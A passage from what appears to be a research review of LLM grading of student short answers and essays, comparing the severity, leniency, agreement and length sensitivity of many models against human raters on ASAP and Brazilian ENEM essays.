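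Mixtral wrote its own analytic rubrics under several conditions, and a smaller language model judged whether Mixtral's rules meant the same as the human ones. The F1 score combines the share of Mixtral's rules that matched a human rule with the share of human rules that Mixtral covered, and is 1 for a perfect match. Mixtral then used each rubric to score 100 answers per question, with about the same number at each score level.

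| Rubric used for scoring | Match with human rubric (F1) | Scoring accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No analytic rubric | – | 34.8% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing one human rubric for another question | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing human rubrics for the 11 other questions | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus some scored answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |
| The same 11 rubrics, plus the question's holistic rubric | 0.75 | 54.6% |
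| Human | 1.00 | 50.4% |

Supplying the human rubric thus raised Mixtral's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The paper's text gives the two figures as 33.5% and 50.2%. But without an analytic rubric, Mixtral did little or no better than random guessing, which would be right at least a third of the time because each question had two or three score levels.

Surprisingly, the scored answers made Mixtral's rules much less like the human ones, and many of the new rules only listed things to mention. For a question about how heating changes the movement of water molecules, one rule required only that the student's model show the molecules before and after heating, so a student could satisfy it without saying that heating speeds them up.

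Xiaoming Zhai, who co-wrote the study, calls the resulting mistake "over-inferring" in a University of Georgia press release. In his example, a student writes that the temperature rises, and the LLM infers that the student knows the particles move faster. A human grader would not infer this from what the student wrote. A grader that over-infers will be lenient towards answers that use the right vocabulary but explain nothing. GPT-4 may have made a similar mistake in the classroom-video study.

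Wu and colleagues report accuracy but not whether the wrong scores were too high or too low, so their study doesn't measure how much leniency this causes. The keyword rules are also indirect evidence of how Mixtral scores, since a model can write one set of rules and score differently when given none.

Keyword rules did not make the scores much worse. Mixtral's accuracy was 48.4% with them and 49.4% with the rubrics it wrote without seeing scored answers, a difference well within chance for 1,200 answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that students who use the right keywords have usually understood the science as well. They report a rank correlation of 0.94 between how human-like a rubric was and how accurately Mixtral scored with it, but this comes from only six conditions, four of which had accuracies within two points of each other. The data show that having a rubric helped Mixtral a great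 deal, but they are much weaker evidence that a more human-like rubric helped more, especially since Mixtral wrote the most accurate one itself.

*Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, gives a further reason for doubt. It used a newer small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to score answers to ten short-answer questions. The expert rubrics raised the model's average QWK from about 0.49 to 0.55 but lowered QWK on four questions, in one case by only 0.001. A procedure that repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, using the model's errors on human-scored answers, produced the best result on nine of the ten questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "partially correct" rely on human judgement and that LLMs interpret them inconsistently. Their procedure tallied over-scoring and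 under-scoring at each step, but they publish only QWK.

### Signed errors in 2026 studies

Most of the recent work on short answers also leaves out severity. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results and found that models of the type behind ChatGPT had a QWK 0.37 lower, on average, than encoder models, an older type that developers usually train on scored answers. That fits EvoGrader's advantage in accuracy but doesn't show which type grades more leniently.

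*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) also reports errors without their direction, but the direction can be inferred for some answers. In the study, 152 high-school students explained, in Hebrew, why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. An expert scored each answer for ten elements. If an answer contains none of them, a grader can only err by giving too much credit, and if it contains all ten, only by giving too little. The table shows the average number of elements each grader got wrong at these two extremes, with the smoking question first and the anaemia question second.

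| Grader | Undeserved credit, answers worth 0 | Missing credit, answers worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Trained scorer | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.10 / 0.71 | 0.09 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 / 5.57 | 0.09 / 2.18 |

All three LLMs wrongly gave credit to the worst answers more than they wrongly withheld it from the best ones, while the trained scorer did the opposite. Regression to the mean can't explain much of this, because the second expert almost always agreed with the first on the best and worst answers. Some leniency remained even though the LLMs had ten scored examples for each element. But the fractions suggest that each average comes from only about ten answers. The LLMs also made many of their errors on middling answers, where GPT-5.2 typically got two or three elements wrong. It isn't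 known whether these errors were lenient or harsh, a question Gurin Schleifer and colleagues leave to future work.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) does give figures for calculating an overall offset. Three LLMs scored 996 science answers from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria, and an answer counted as correct if its average was at least 3. Zhao and Li compared the results with the dataset's official labels, which counted about 250 of the answers as correct. Precision and recall refer only to correct answers here, so recall divided by precision is the number of answers a model accepted as a proportion of the official number.

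GPT's precision and recall were both 0.692, so it accepted the same number of answers as were officially labeled correct, and its offset was zero. However, about 77 of the answers it accepted were wrong, and it rejected about as many correct ones. DeepSeek was slightly lenient, accepting about 5% more answers than the official number. Qianwen had a precision of 0.740 and a recall of 0.500, so it accepted about a third fewer than the official number, and its offset was about −0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

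These offsets depend heavily on the cut-off. Qianwen's scores for officially correct answers averaged 2.92, just below the 3 needed to count as correct, so a slightly lower cut-off would have made the model much less severe.

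## American school essays: from reports of harshness to a test of 22 models

An essay rubric leaves a grader more room for judgement than a list of scientific ideas, because careful readers can disagree about how well an essay shows qualities such as mastery and critical thinking. Much of the research on LLM essay scoring uses two public collections of American school essays. The Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition for scoring software, released about 13,000 essays on eight tasks. ASAP 2.0 contains about 24,000 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 10, each about a text the student had read. People scored these from 1 to 6. The early studies found LLMs harsh, sometimes extremely so. In later studies, whether LLMs were harsh or lenient depended on the model, the prompt and the essays.

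### Early reports of harshness

In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) gave ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the rubrics and guidelines that human raters had used for two ASAP tasks. Task 1 had 1,783 eighth-graders write about whether computers are good for society, and people scored the essays from 1 to 6. Task 7 had 1,569 seventh-graders write about patience, and each rater scored the essays from 0 to 12.

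| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | ChatGPT 3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, mean | 4.26 | 4.27 | 1.90 | 3.62 |
| Task 1, standard deviation | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Task 7, mean | 8.02 | 8.04 | 2.07 | 2.66 |

On Task 1, ChatGPT's offset was about −2.4 and Llama 2's about −0.6. ChatGPT was harsh on essays of every quality, and its scores barely distinguished weak essays from strong ones. They averaged 1.21 on the 28 essays that people had scored 1 to 2, and 2.01 on the 806 that people had scored 4 to 6. Adding a constant to every score would have corrected the average but not the ranking, because ChatGPT's scores had a correlation below 0.25 with either rater's.

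*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Kundu and Barbosa joined, tested six models on the same two tasks. These included Llama 2 and ChatGPT 3.5 again, along with the newer GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4. Llama 2 was far less harsh this time. In the first study it scored the Task 7 essays 5.4 points too low on average. In the follow-up its errors on the same essays, whether too high or too low, averaged about 2.5 points, so its scores were at most about that far too low on average. The most likely reason is a change in the prompt.

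When Mathew and colleagues sorted essays by human score, they found that most of the models scored weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower. The model's score minus the human score fell in a nearly straight line as the human score rose. The pattern varied by model and task. On Task 1, Llama 3 and Llama 4 scored the weakest essays about the same as people did and most of the others lower, while GPT-5 mini scored the weakest essays clearly higher. On Task 7, nearly all the models scored most essays lower than people did.

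Regression to the mean accounts for some of this. The two raters' scores on Task 1 had a correlation of 0.72, so essays that got a 6 from the first rater would average only about 5.5 from the second. The second rater would therefore appear half a point too harsh on the best essays. Mathew and colleagues found similar results when they used the second rater's scores as the reference, but those scores are also error-prone.

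Mathew and colleagues also read the essays on which models and people differed most. Essays that the models scored higher than people did were typically readable but short and underdeveloped, and the models' comments often included the point that the essay addressed the question. Essays that the models scored lower were well developed but contained small mistakes, which were mentioned in the models' comments. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that a language checker could find, usually in spelling. The researchers suggest that people forgive such errors when the argument is good, but add that existing datasets can't test this.

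GPT-4o also graded harshly in one large test. In June 2024, two ETS researchers compared its scores with human ones on essays from PERSUADE, a collection that ASAP 2.0 extends, and shared a draft with The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. The same researchers wrote *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024). According to FutureEd, an education think tank, people gave the 13,121 essays an average score of 3.7 and GPT-4o gave them 2.8, an offset of −0.9.

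### Eighteen open-weight models with the same instructions

These studies each tested a few models, with different prompts and essays, so they can't show whether LLMs are generally harsh. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 18 open-weight models the same prompt and the same 1,000 essays, drawn at random from ASAP 2.0. The prompt contained the official rubric, one essay at a time, and an instruction to act as an expert rater, but no scored examples. For each essay, the model returned a whole-number score from 1 to 6 and a one-sentence reason. The human scores in the sample average 2.94, with a standard deviation of 1.06.

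| Model | Offset | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.49 | 0.27 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| MiniMax-M3 | −0.43 | 0.39 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.25 | 0.51 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −0.21 | 0.28 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.09 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
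| GLM-5.1 | −0.01 | 0.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | +0.11 | 0.50 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +0.14 | 0.43 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +0.22 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.28 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.28 | 0.43 |

Twelve of the 18 models gave lower scores than people on average. With 1,000 essays, the standard error of an offset is about 0.03, so the offsets for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are too close to zero to call those models severe. Nine models were therefore severe, six were lenient and three were about level. The Qwen figure is the least reliable because the model returned a usable score for only 22% of the essays. Half of the models had offsets within the usual limit of 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.16 points here, but none reached the usual minimum QWK of 0.70.

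Rangel and Davalos conclude that reports of harsh or lenient LLMs describe particular models rather than LLM scoring in general. Even within model families, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 0.32 points more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and MiniMax-M3 was 0.29 points harsher than the older MiniMax-M2.7.

Larger models tended to give higher scores relative to people, with a rank correlation of about 0.57 between size and offset. All seven models with fewer than 300 billion parameters gave lower scores than people did, while six of the 11 larger ones gave higher scores and five gave lower. This is only weak evidence that small models tend to be harsher, because several models come from the same family and the developers haven't confirmed every size.

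Rangel and Davalos also tested four proprietary models, all from Anthropic, on the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest QWK, 0.748, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.734. Both are close to the 0.745 agreement between two people on this dataset. But the 95% intervals run from 0.59 to 0.85 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.61 to 0.81 for Opus 5.5. Both overlap with the interval for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model on the full sample, which had a QWK of 0.594 on the same 50 essays. Rangel and Davalos don't give offsets for the Claude models, and 50 essays would only be enough to estimate an offset to within about 0.2 points either way, so it is unknown whether the strongest models in the test were lenient or severe.

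### How much the prompt matters

Rangel and Davalos used one prompt. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared two prompts on all 24,728 ASAP 2.0 essays. In the short one, they told the model that it was an expert essay grader and gave it the lowest and highest possible scores. The longer one also included the full rubric, which describes each score from "severe flaws" to "outstanding critical thinking". The table shows the offsets, with those from the 1,000-essay test in the last column.

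| Model | Short prompt | Full rubric | Full rubric, 1,000-essay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 | −0.44 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 | −0.05 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 | −0.34 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.45 | −1.11 | −0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.47 | −0.68 | −0.38 |

The rubric made every model less harsh, by 0.22 to 0.79 points. One possible reason is that a model told only to act as an expert compares a 13-year-old's essay with good adult writing, while the rubric defines what is enough for a 3 or a 4. Kucia and colleagues didn't test this, and the rubric didn't explicitly mention the students' ages.

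The two gpt-oss models appear in both studies, and Rangel and Davalos describe their results as a close replication. The QWK values were close, at 0.317 and 0.299 for the larger model and 0.268 and 0.261 for the smaller, but severity differed. The smaller model was 1.11 points too harsh in one study and 0.49 in the other, although both teams supplied the rubric and used the setting that minimises randomness. The essays came from the same collection, so the difference probably comes from the wording of the prompt, the required output format or the way the model was run. A school that chose a model by its published QWK could easily get a different offset from the one in the paper.

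### Few scores at either end

All 18 open-weight models clustered their scores in the middle of the scale. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' scores, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 clustered its scores as much as the others did, even though its offset was almost exactly zero.

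Some of this is again regression to the mean. If two people's scores have a correlation of about 0.745, the second person would give an average of about 5.2 to essays the first scored 6, and about 1.5 to essays the first scored 1. Regression would then account for about 0.8 of the 2-point shortfall at the top and 0.5 of the 1.15-point excess at the bottom, or less if the reference scores were a consensus. The shortfall at the top is also based on only ten essays.

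The rest is real compression, but not excessive for graders that agree so weakly with people. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores and a rank correlation of 0.53 with them. By the least-squares rule, a trained scorer with that correlation would have only about 0.53 times the human spread. Stretching the models' scores over the full scale would produce more 1s and 6s, but many would go to the wrong essays.

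Compression also makes the offset depend on how good the essays are. A grader that stays near 3 will look lenient on a weak batch and harsh on a strong one. In the ASAP 2.0 sample, essays about a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys had the lowest human average (2.52), and the median model's offset on them was +0.11. Essays about driverless cars had the highest human average (3.23), and the offset was −0.25. Across all seven topics in the sample, the correlation between the human average and the offset is about −0.73. Seven topics are too few to establish the size of the effect, but it could explain part of the harshness in the earlier studies, where the human averages were 4.3 and 3.7 on similar six-point scales. It can't explain ChatGPT 3.5's average of 1.90, which is well below 3.

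### Long essays and short ones

Human scores in the ASAP 2.0 sample rise more steeply with essay length than the median model's do. Their rank correlation with word count was 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the median model. In the shortest fifth of the essays (234 words or fewer), the human average was 1.88 and the median model scored 0.52 points higher. In the longest fifth (478 words or more), the human average was 4.07 and the median model scored 0.78 points lower. From the shortest fifth to the longest, human scores thus rose by about 2.2 points and the median model's by about 0.9.

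The models' largest disagreements with people follow the same pattern. On 36 of the 1,000 essays, at least two-thirds of the models differed from the human score by two or more points. They scored 24 of these essays lower than people did and 12 higher. The median length was 674 words for the 24 and 236 words for the 12.

Much of this would happen with any grader that agreed only weakly with people. If a model's scores were related to length only through the quality that people saw in the essays, their correlation with length would be about 0.53 × 0.73, or 0.39. Random error in the human scores lowers this estimate, and correcting for it (dividing by 0.745) gives 0.52. The actual correlation, 0.42, lies between the two estimates. So the models may give length somewhat less weight than people do, but most of the gap between 0.42 and 0.73 reflects their weaker agreement with people overall.

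Some models are more sensitive to length. In Kundu and Barbosa's study, Llama 2's scores on Task 1 had a correlation of 0.66 with length. The first rater's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with length and 0.59 with Llama 2's scores, which would lead one to expect a correlation of about 0.44 between Llama 2's scores and length. Llama 2 therefore seems to have favoured long essays even more than its agreement with people would suggest. ChatGPT 3.5 hardly responded to length, with a correlation of 0.20.

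Whether the models are wrong about long essays depends on why people score them higher. A good argument needs reasons, evidence and answers to objections, which take up space. Kundu and Barbosa attribute the higher scores to better writers producing more good sentences in the time allowed. If so, a model that gives a 3 to a thin 200-word essay because it addresses the question has failed to penalize the lack of development, and the half-point of leniency on short essays is an error.

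Alternatively, raters may reward length itself. Rangel and Davalos found that word count alone, converted to scores using 100 human-scored essays, reached a QWK of 0.688 on the rest. No open-weight model did as well without using human-scored essays. They suggest that models which give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes. In that case, the models' lower scores on long essays would partly correct a fault in the human scores. Dylan Wiliam, a British specialist in educational assessment, asked in a comment on another study of these essays whether it is fair to give students a rubric and then score them on qualities it doesn't mention.

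Kundu and Barbosa also found that human scores on Task 1 rose slightly with the number of spelling mistakes (a correlation of 0.11 to 0.13), while ChatGPT's fell slightly (−0.15). They take this as a sign that raters overlook parts of the rubric. But they counted mistakes per essay rather than per hundred words, and longer essays offer more chances for mistakes. If raters preferred long essays for good reasons, their scores would still rise with the number of spelling mistakes.

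Correlations can't separate these explanations, because both predict that people will give long essays high scores. Researchers could test them by adding repetition to essays, or cutting it from long ones, and having people and models score both versions. A rater who responds to development should give the two versions about the same score, while one who responds to length should score the longer version higher. None of these studies did this, so it is unknown why the models score long essays lower than people do.

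### Trained scorers on similar essays

Trained scorers agree with people much better than the open-weight LLMs do. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, trained several models on human-scored ASAP 2.0 essays. The best of these, Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, had a QWK of 0.798. Rangel and Davalos give a range of 0.78 to 0.80 for such models, compared with 0.745 between two people and 0.604 for the best open-weight LLM not trained on these essays. Ormerod and Kehat also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which did not significantly outperform the older kinds of model. The advantage therefore seems to come more from training on human-scored essays than from the type of model.

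A scorer does better in this comparison if it reproduces the raters' habits. If raters favour length for its own sake, a trained scorer will learn to do the same, and its QWK will rise.

*ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning* (Kim, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with four trained scorers on two sets of essays. The first had 2,687 argumentative essays by students in grades 4 to 7 on whether schools should allow iPads, which people scored from 1 to 7. The second, from an ASAP task, had 1,800 essays by tenth-graders on censorship in libraries, scored from 1 to 6. The trained scorers combined many decision trees. Each tree sorts essays into groups by features such as word count, average word length and emotional tone, then predicts an essay's score as the average human score of the training essays in its group.

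The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) and R² for the machine's scores. RMSE is the typical size of an error in points, with large errors counting for more. R² is the share of the variation in human scores that the machine's scores account for.

| Grader | iPad essays, RMSE | iPad essays, R² | Censorship essays, RMSE | Censorship essays, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rubric only | 1.12 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
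| GPT-3.5, with scored examples | 1.66 | 0.17 | 1.49 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on 91 or 65 essays | 1.15 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Four tree-based scorers | 0.60–0.61 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.57–0.59 |

The trees scored essays better than every version of GPT-3.5 after training on human scores for only 5% of the iPad essays (about 134) or 10% of the censorship essays (about 180). GPT-3.5 did better at identifying whether a student was for or against iPads.

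Kim and colleagues don't report whether GPT-3.5 scored too high or too low, but its average must have differed from the human average, because imperfect correlation and a difference in spread can't explain all of its error. On the censorship essays, the trees' results imply a human standard deviation of about 0.77, assuming the trees' average was close to the human one. With only the rubric, GPT-3.5's squared error was 1.22², or about 1.49. Imperfect correlation explains about 0.44 of this, and the difference in spread explains at most 0.15 if GPT-3.5's scores were no more spread out than people's. The remaining 0.9 or so implies a shift of about one point from the human average. With scored examples, the shift grows to about 1.3 points. For the iPad essays, the same calculation gives a shift of roughly 0.6 points without examples and 1.2 with them.

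The examples, which people often add to a prompt to show a model the scale, seem to have moved GPT-3.5 further from that scale. The shift could be in either direction, and the result may be specific to this old model. On small samples of the ASAP essays, Kundu and Barbosa found that two examples raised ChatGPT's correlation with human scores, in one case from 0.36 to 0.65.

### GPT-4o's scores for different groups of students

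Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), who built ASAP 2.0, tested GPT-4o in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*. They used about 5,200 essays that they had kept out of the public release, so the model couldn't have learned the scores in training. Their prompt contained the rubric, a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received that score. The sample essay for a 6 contains the misspellings "beggining" and "sceintifically", which fits Mathew and colleagues' observation that people overlook small errors in strong essays.

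GPT-4o gave more 3s and 4s than people did and no 6s, and its average was 3.10. If the human average on these essays was close to the 2.94 in Rangel and Davalos's sample, GPT-4o was lenient by about 0.16 points, whereas the ETS researchers had found it severe by 0.9. GPT-4o's averages in the two tests, 3.1 and 2.8, differ much less than the human averages do. Most of the change therefore comes from the human scores, either because the PERSUADE students wrote better or because their raters were more generous. The examples and percentages in the newer prompt may explain some of the rest.

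In the ETS test, GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than people did, with averages of 3.2 and 4.3, according to FutureEd. The gap for white, Black and Hispanic students was about 0.9 points. The ETS researchers considered the extra penalty for Asian American students unfair, though not very large.

Compression could produce a penalty of this size without the model treating anyone differently because of race. People scored the Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall average, and GPT-4o scored them 0.4 above its own. A grader that shrinks every difference from the average by a third would penalize any high-scoring group in the same way, but it would also deduct fewer points from low-scoring groups. If the human averages for white, Black and Hispanic students differed, as average scores often do in American tests, the gaps between their human and GPT-4o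 scores should have differed too, so compression may not be the whole explanation.

Burleigh and colleagues looked mainly at differences between groups in GPT-4o's own scores. The largest was between Asian/Pacific Islander and Black students, with Asian/Pacific Islander students scoring 0.71 standard deviations higher. The differences by family income (0.38), by whether the student was still learning English (0.34) and by gender (0.08) were smaller. The human scores also favoured Asian/Pacific Islander students over Black students, so these gaps aren't evidence that GPT-4o added a bias. Within each group, the difference between GPT-4o's average score and the human average was small or negligible.

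Even when averages are similar, treatment can be unequal at the top of the scale. Burleigh and colleagues point out that students from groups with historically low scores may lose credit that a human teacher would have given them. GPT-4o gave no 6s, so every student whose essay people had scored 6 lost at least one point, regardless of group.

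## Brazilian practice essays: twelve models and their successive versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether a model's harshness or leniency stays the same in another country's exam and in the model's next version, which the tests on American essays don't show. It used twelve models and essays in two languages, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Nearly every model was harsher than people in both languages, but the size of the gap between their scores and people's depended on the exam, the form of the rubric and the version of the model.

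The main test used 977 essays that Brazilian students wrote as practice for the ENEM, the national exam that most of the country's universities use for admission. They come from a public collection that Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura describe in *Essay-BR* (2021). Each essay argues a point of view on an issue and proposes a solution. Graders score five competencies (formal Portuguese, grasp of the topic, argument, cohesion and the proposed solution) from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. Sunkavalli added 350 essays from each of four ASAP tasks, including the two that Kundu and Barbosa used.

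The models received a rubric and one essay at a time, and could return only scores, without explanations. They scored every essay at least three times. The table gives the models' offsets, in points for the ENEM essays and as a percentage of the score range for the ASAP essays.

| Model | ENEM offset | ENEM correlation with human score | ASAP task 1 | ASAP task 2 | ASAP task 7 | ASAP task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
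| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −26.5% | −18.0% | −27.5% | −4.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −9.3% | −4.4% | −27.8% | −5.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −25.2% | −12.2% | −38.9% | −8.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −23.4% | −8.0% | −31.6% | −1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −23.8% | −13.4% | −35.8% | −14.0% |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −23.9% | −15.5% | −23.9% | −3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | – | – | – | – |
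| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −19.7% | −11.0% | −30.3% | −7.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −42.3% | −26.7% | −31.9% | −24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −21.3% | −10.9% | −31.7% | −7.4% |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −26.2% | −21.2% | −30.6% | −9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −23.6% | −15.9% | −27.9% | −6.4% |

### A spread of 219 points

Llama 3.3 was the only lenient model on the ENEM essays, and Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest. They were 219 points apart, or about 44 per competency, which is more than one full step on the scale. Yet all twelve models' correlations with the human scores lie between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations are almost no help in identifying the harsh models.

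Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. The usual limit of 0.15 standard deviations would then be 27 points, and only Nova 2 Lite meets it.

Removing the offsets would change which model looks most accurate. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest RMSE of the twelve, 243 points, but without its offset it would have the smallest, about 153 (the square root of 243² − 189²). Llama 3.3's RMSE would fall only from 183 to about 180 and would then be the largest. The same figures imply that Llama 3.3's scores were about as spread out as the human scores, and Sonnet 4.6's about half as spread out. With a correlation near 0.5, a least-squares fit would also produce scores with half the human spread. Sonnet 4.6 therefore graded much like a trained scoring model with 189 points subtracted from every essay.

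Real trained scorers made errors of about that size. Utino and Mann, in *From Zero-shot to Self-generated References*, list two with RMSEs of 159 and 164 on 686 essays from the original version of the same collection. The samples differ, but this suggests that trained scorers may do better on these essays mainly because they have little or no offset. Utino and Mann also tested five open-weight LLMs but don't report whether the scores were too high or too low.

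### Harsher still on American essays

Eleven of the twelve models scored the ASAP essays, because access to Sonnet 4 ended partway through the study. All eleven were harsher than the average of the two human raters on all four tasks. On task 1, scored from 1 to 6, Haiku 4.5 was about 2.1 points below the human average, which made it nearly as harsh as the much older ChatGPT 3.5 in Kundu and Barbosa's test.

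The gap between the harshest and most lenient model was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the task, while the two human raters differed by about 1%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the harshest and most lenient of eleven graders will usually be further apart than two graders. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. Even this may exaggerate the contrast, because if several people shared the role of "rater 1" and several others that of "rater 2", their individual differences would largely have averaged out.

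A model's severity on one exam only weakly predicted its severity on the other. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between the ENEM offset and the average ASAP offset is only about 0.32. Llama 3.3, the lenient model in Portuguese, scored the ASAP essays too low by an average of 19% of the range. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest model on ENEM but ranked in the middle of the group on ASAP.

### Rewording the rubric

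Sunkavalli also had the models score some of the essays with a reworded rubric in each language, and checked whether the models kept the same order from most to least severe. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so about 3 pairs swapped in Portuguese and 12 in English. Only the Portuguese result met the criterion of 0.8 that Sunkavalli had set.

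This doesn't necessarily mean that the models were more sensitive to wording in English. On ASAP task 1, nine of the eleven offsets lie within 7 percentage points of each other, or about a third of a point on the scale, so a small change in wording could reorder those models. The overall spread on that task changed less, from 33% of the range to 26%.

The form of the rubric affected the models' severity even in Portuguese. When the models gave a single score from 0 to 1,000 instead of five scores that add up to it, some became harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 human standard deviations, or roughly 140 points. A different rubric could therefore explain much of the change between the two exams, although the students, the language and the human standard also differ.

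### New versions, new offsets

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how much more lenient (positive) or severe (negative) the newer model in each pair was, with the average change on the four ASAP tasks in the last column.

| Change of model | ENEM, points | ENEM QWK | ASAP, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | +3.3% |
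| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | −0.6% |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | +10.3% |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | −2.0% |

Sunkavalli used a permutation test to check whether the ENEM shifts were due to chance. If two versions were equally severe, which one gave a particular essay the higher score would be a matter of chance. The test therefore flips the sign of the score difference at random for each essay, calculates the average difference for every pair of versions and records the largest. Repeating this many times shows how large a shift chance alone can produce. All five observed shifts, including the 19-point one, exceeded the 99th percentile of these recorded values.

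Newer models were not consistently harsher or more lenient, even within one family. On the Brazilian essays, Sonnet's first update made it 45 points more lenient, and its second made it 133 points harsher. The second update had the opposite effect on the American essays, making Sonnet slightly more lenient.

Sunkavalli predicted that severity would shift while QWK stayed the same, so people who monitored only agreement would miss the change. The prediction was wrong for four of the five pairs, where QWK clearly changed too. It held for the Llama pair, whose offset went from +30 to −40 while QWK, which doesn't distinguish leniency from harshness, stayed at 0.38.

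All twelve models ran on one commercial platform, Amazon Bedrock, so a change in how the platform runs a model could explain part of a shift between versions. Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by using downloadable models with fixed weights. They had successive versions score machine-learning research proposals, and the results were just as mixed. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 seemed somewhat stricter than Gemma 3, but the difference was not clear on the larger set of proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in that set the same score, so its average is almost meaningless.

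More recent models also differ greatly from their predecessors. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Guo had models review papers submitted to an AI conference. The share of papers given one of the two favourable ratings fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and by 53 between two Gemini models. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the papers favourably, human reviewers 31% and Opus 5.5 12%. Opus 4.6 was therefore far more lenient than the human reviewers, although it had been 147 points too harsh on the Brazilian essays.

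To find the source of the change, Guo also had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the two versions' written critiques without seeing their scores. The share it rated favourably was 35 percentage points lower for the newer version. When Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, the newer version's still listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version's. The newer version therefore seems harsher partly because it reports more weaknesses. Sunkavalli's models wrote no critiques, so it is unknown whether the same is true of the essay scores.

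### Why repeated scoring doesn't correct the offset

An LLM can give the same essay a different score each time it grades it, and an obvious remedy is to average several attempts. Treating each score as a sum of parts helps show what averaging achieves. Sunkavalli estimated how much each part varied on the ENEM essays, and the figures below give those estimates as standard deviations.

| Part of the score | Standard deviation, points | Shrinks with repeated scoring? |
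|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays that the models agree on | 121 | No |
| The model's general severity | 64 | No |
| The model's particular view of an essay | 59 | No |
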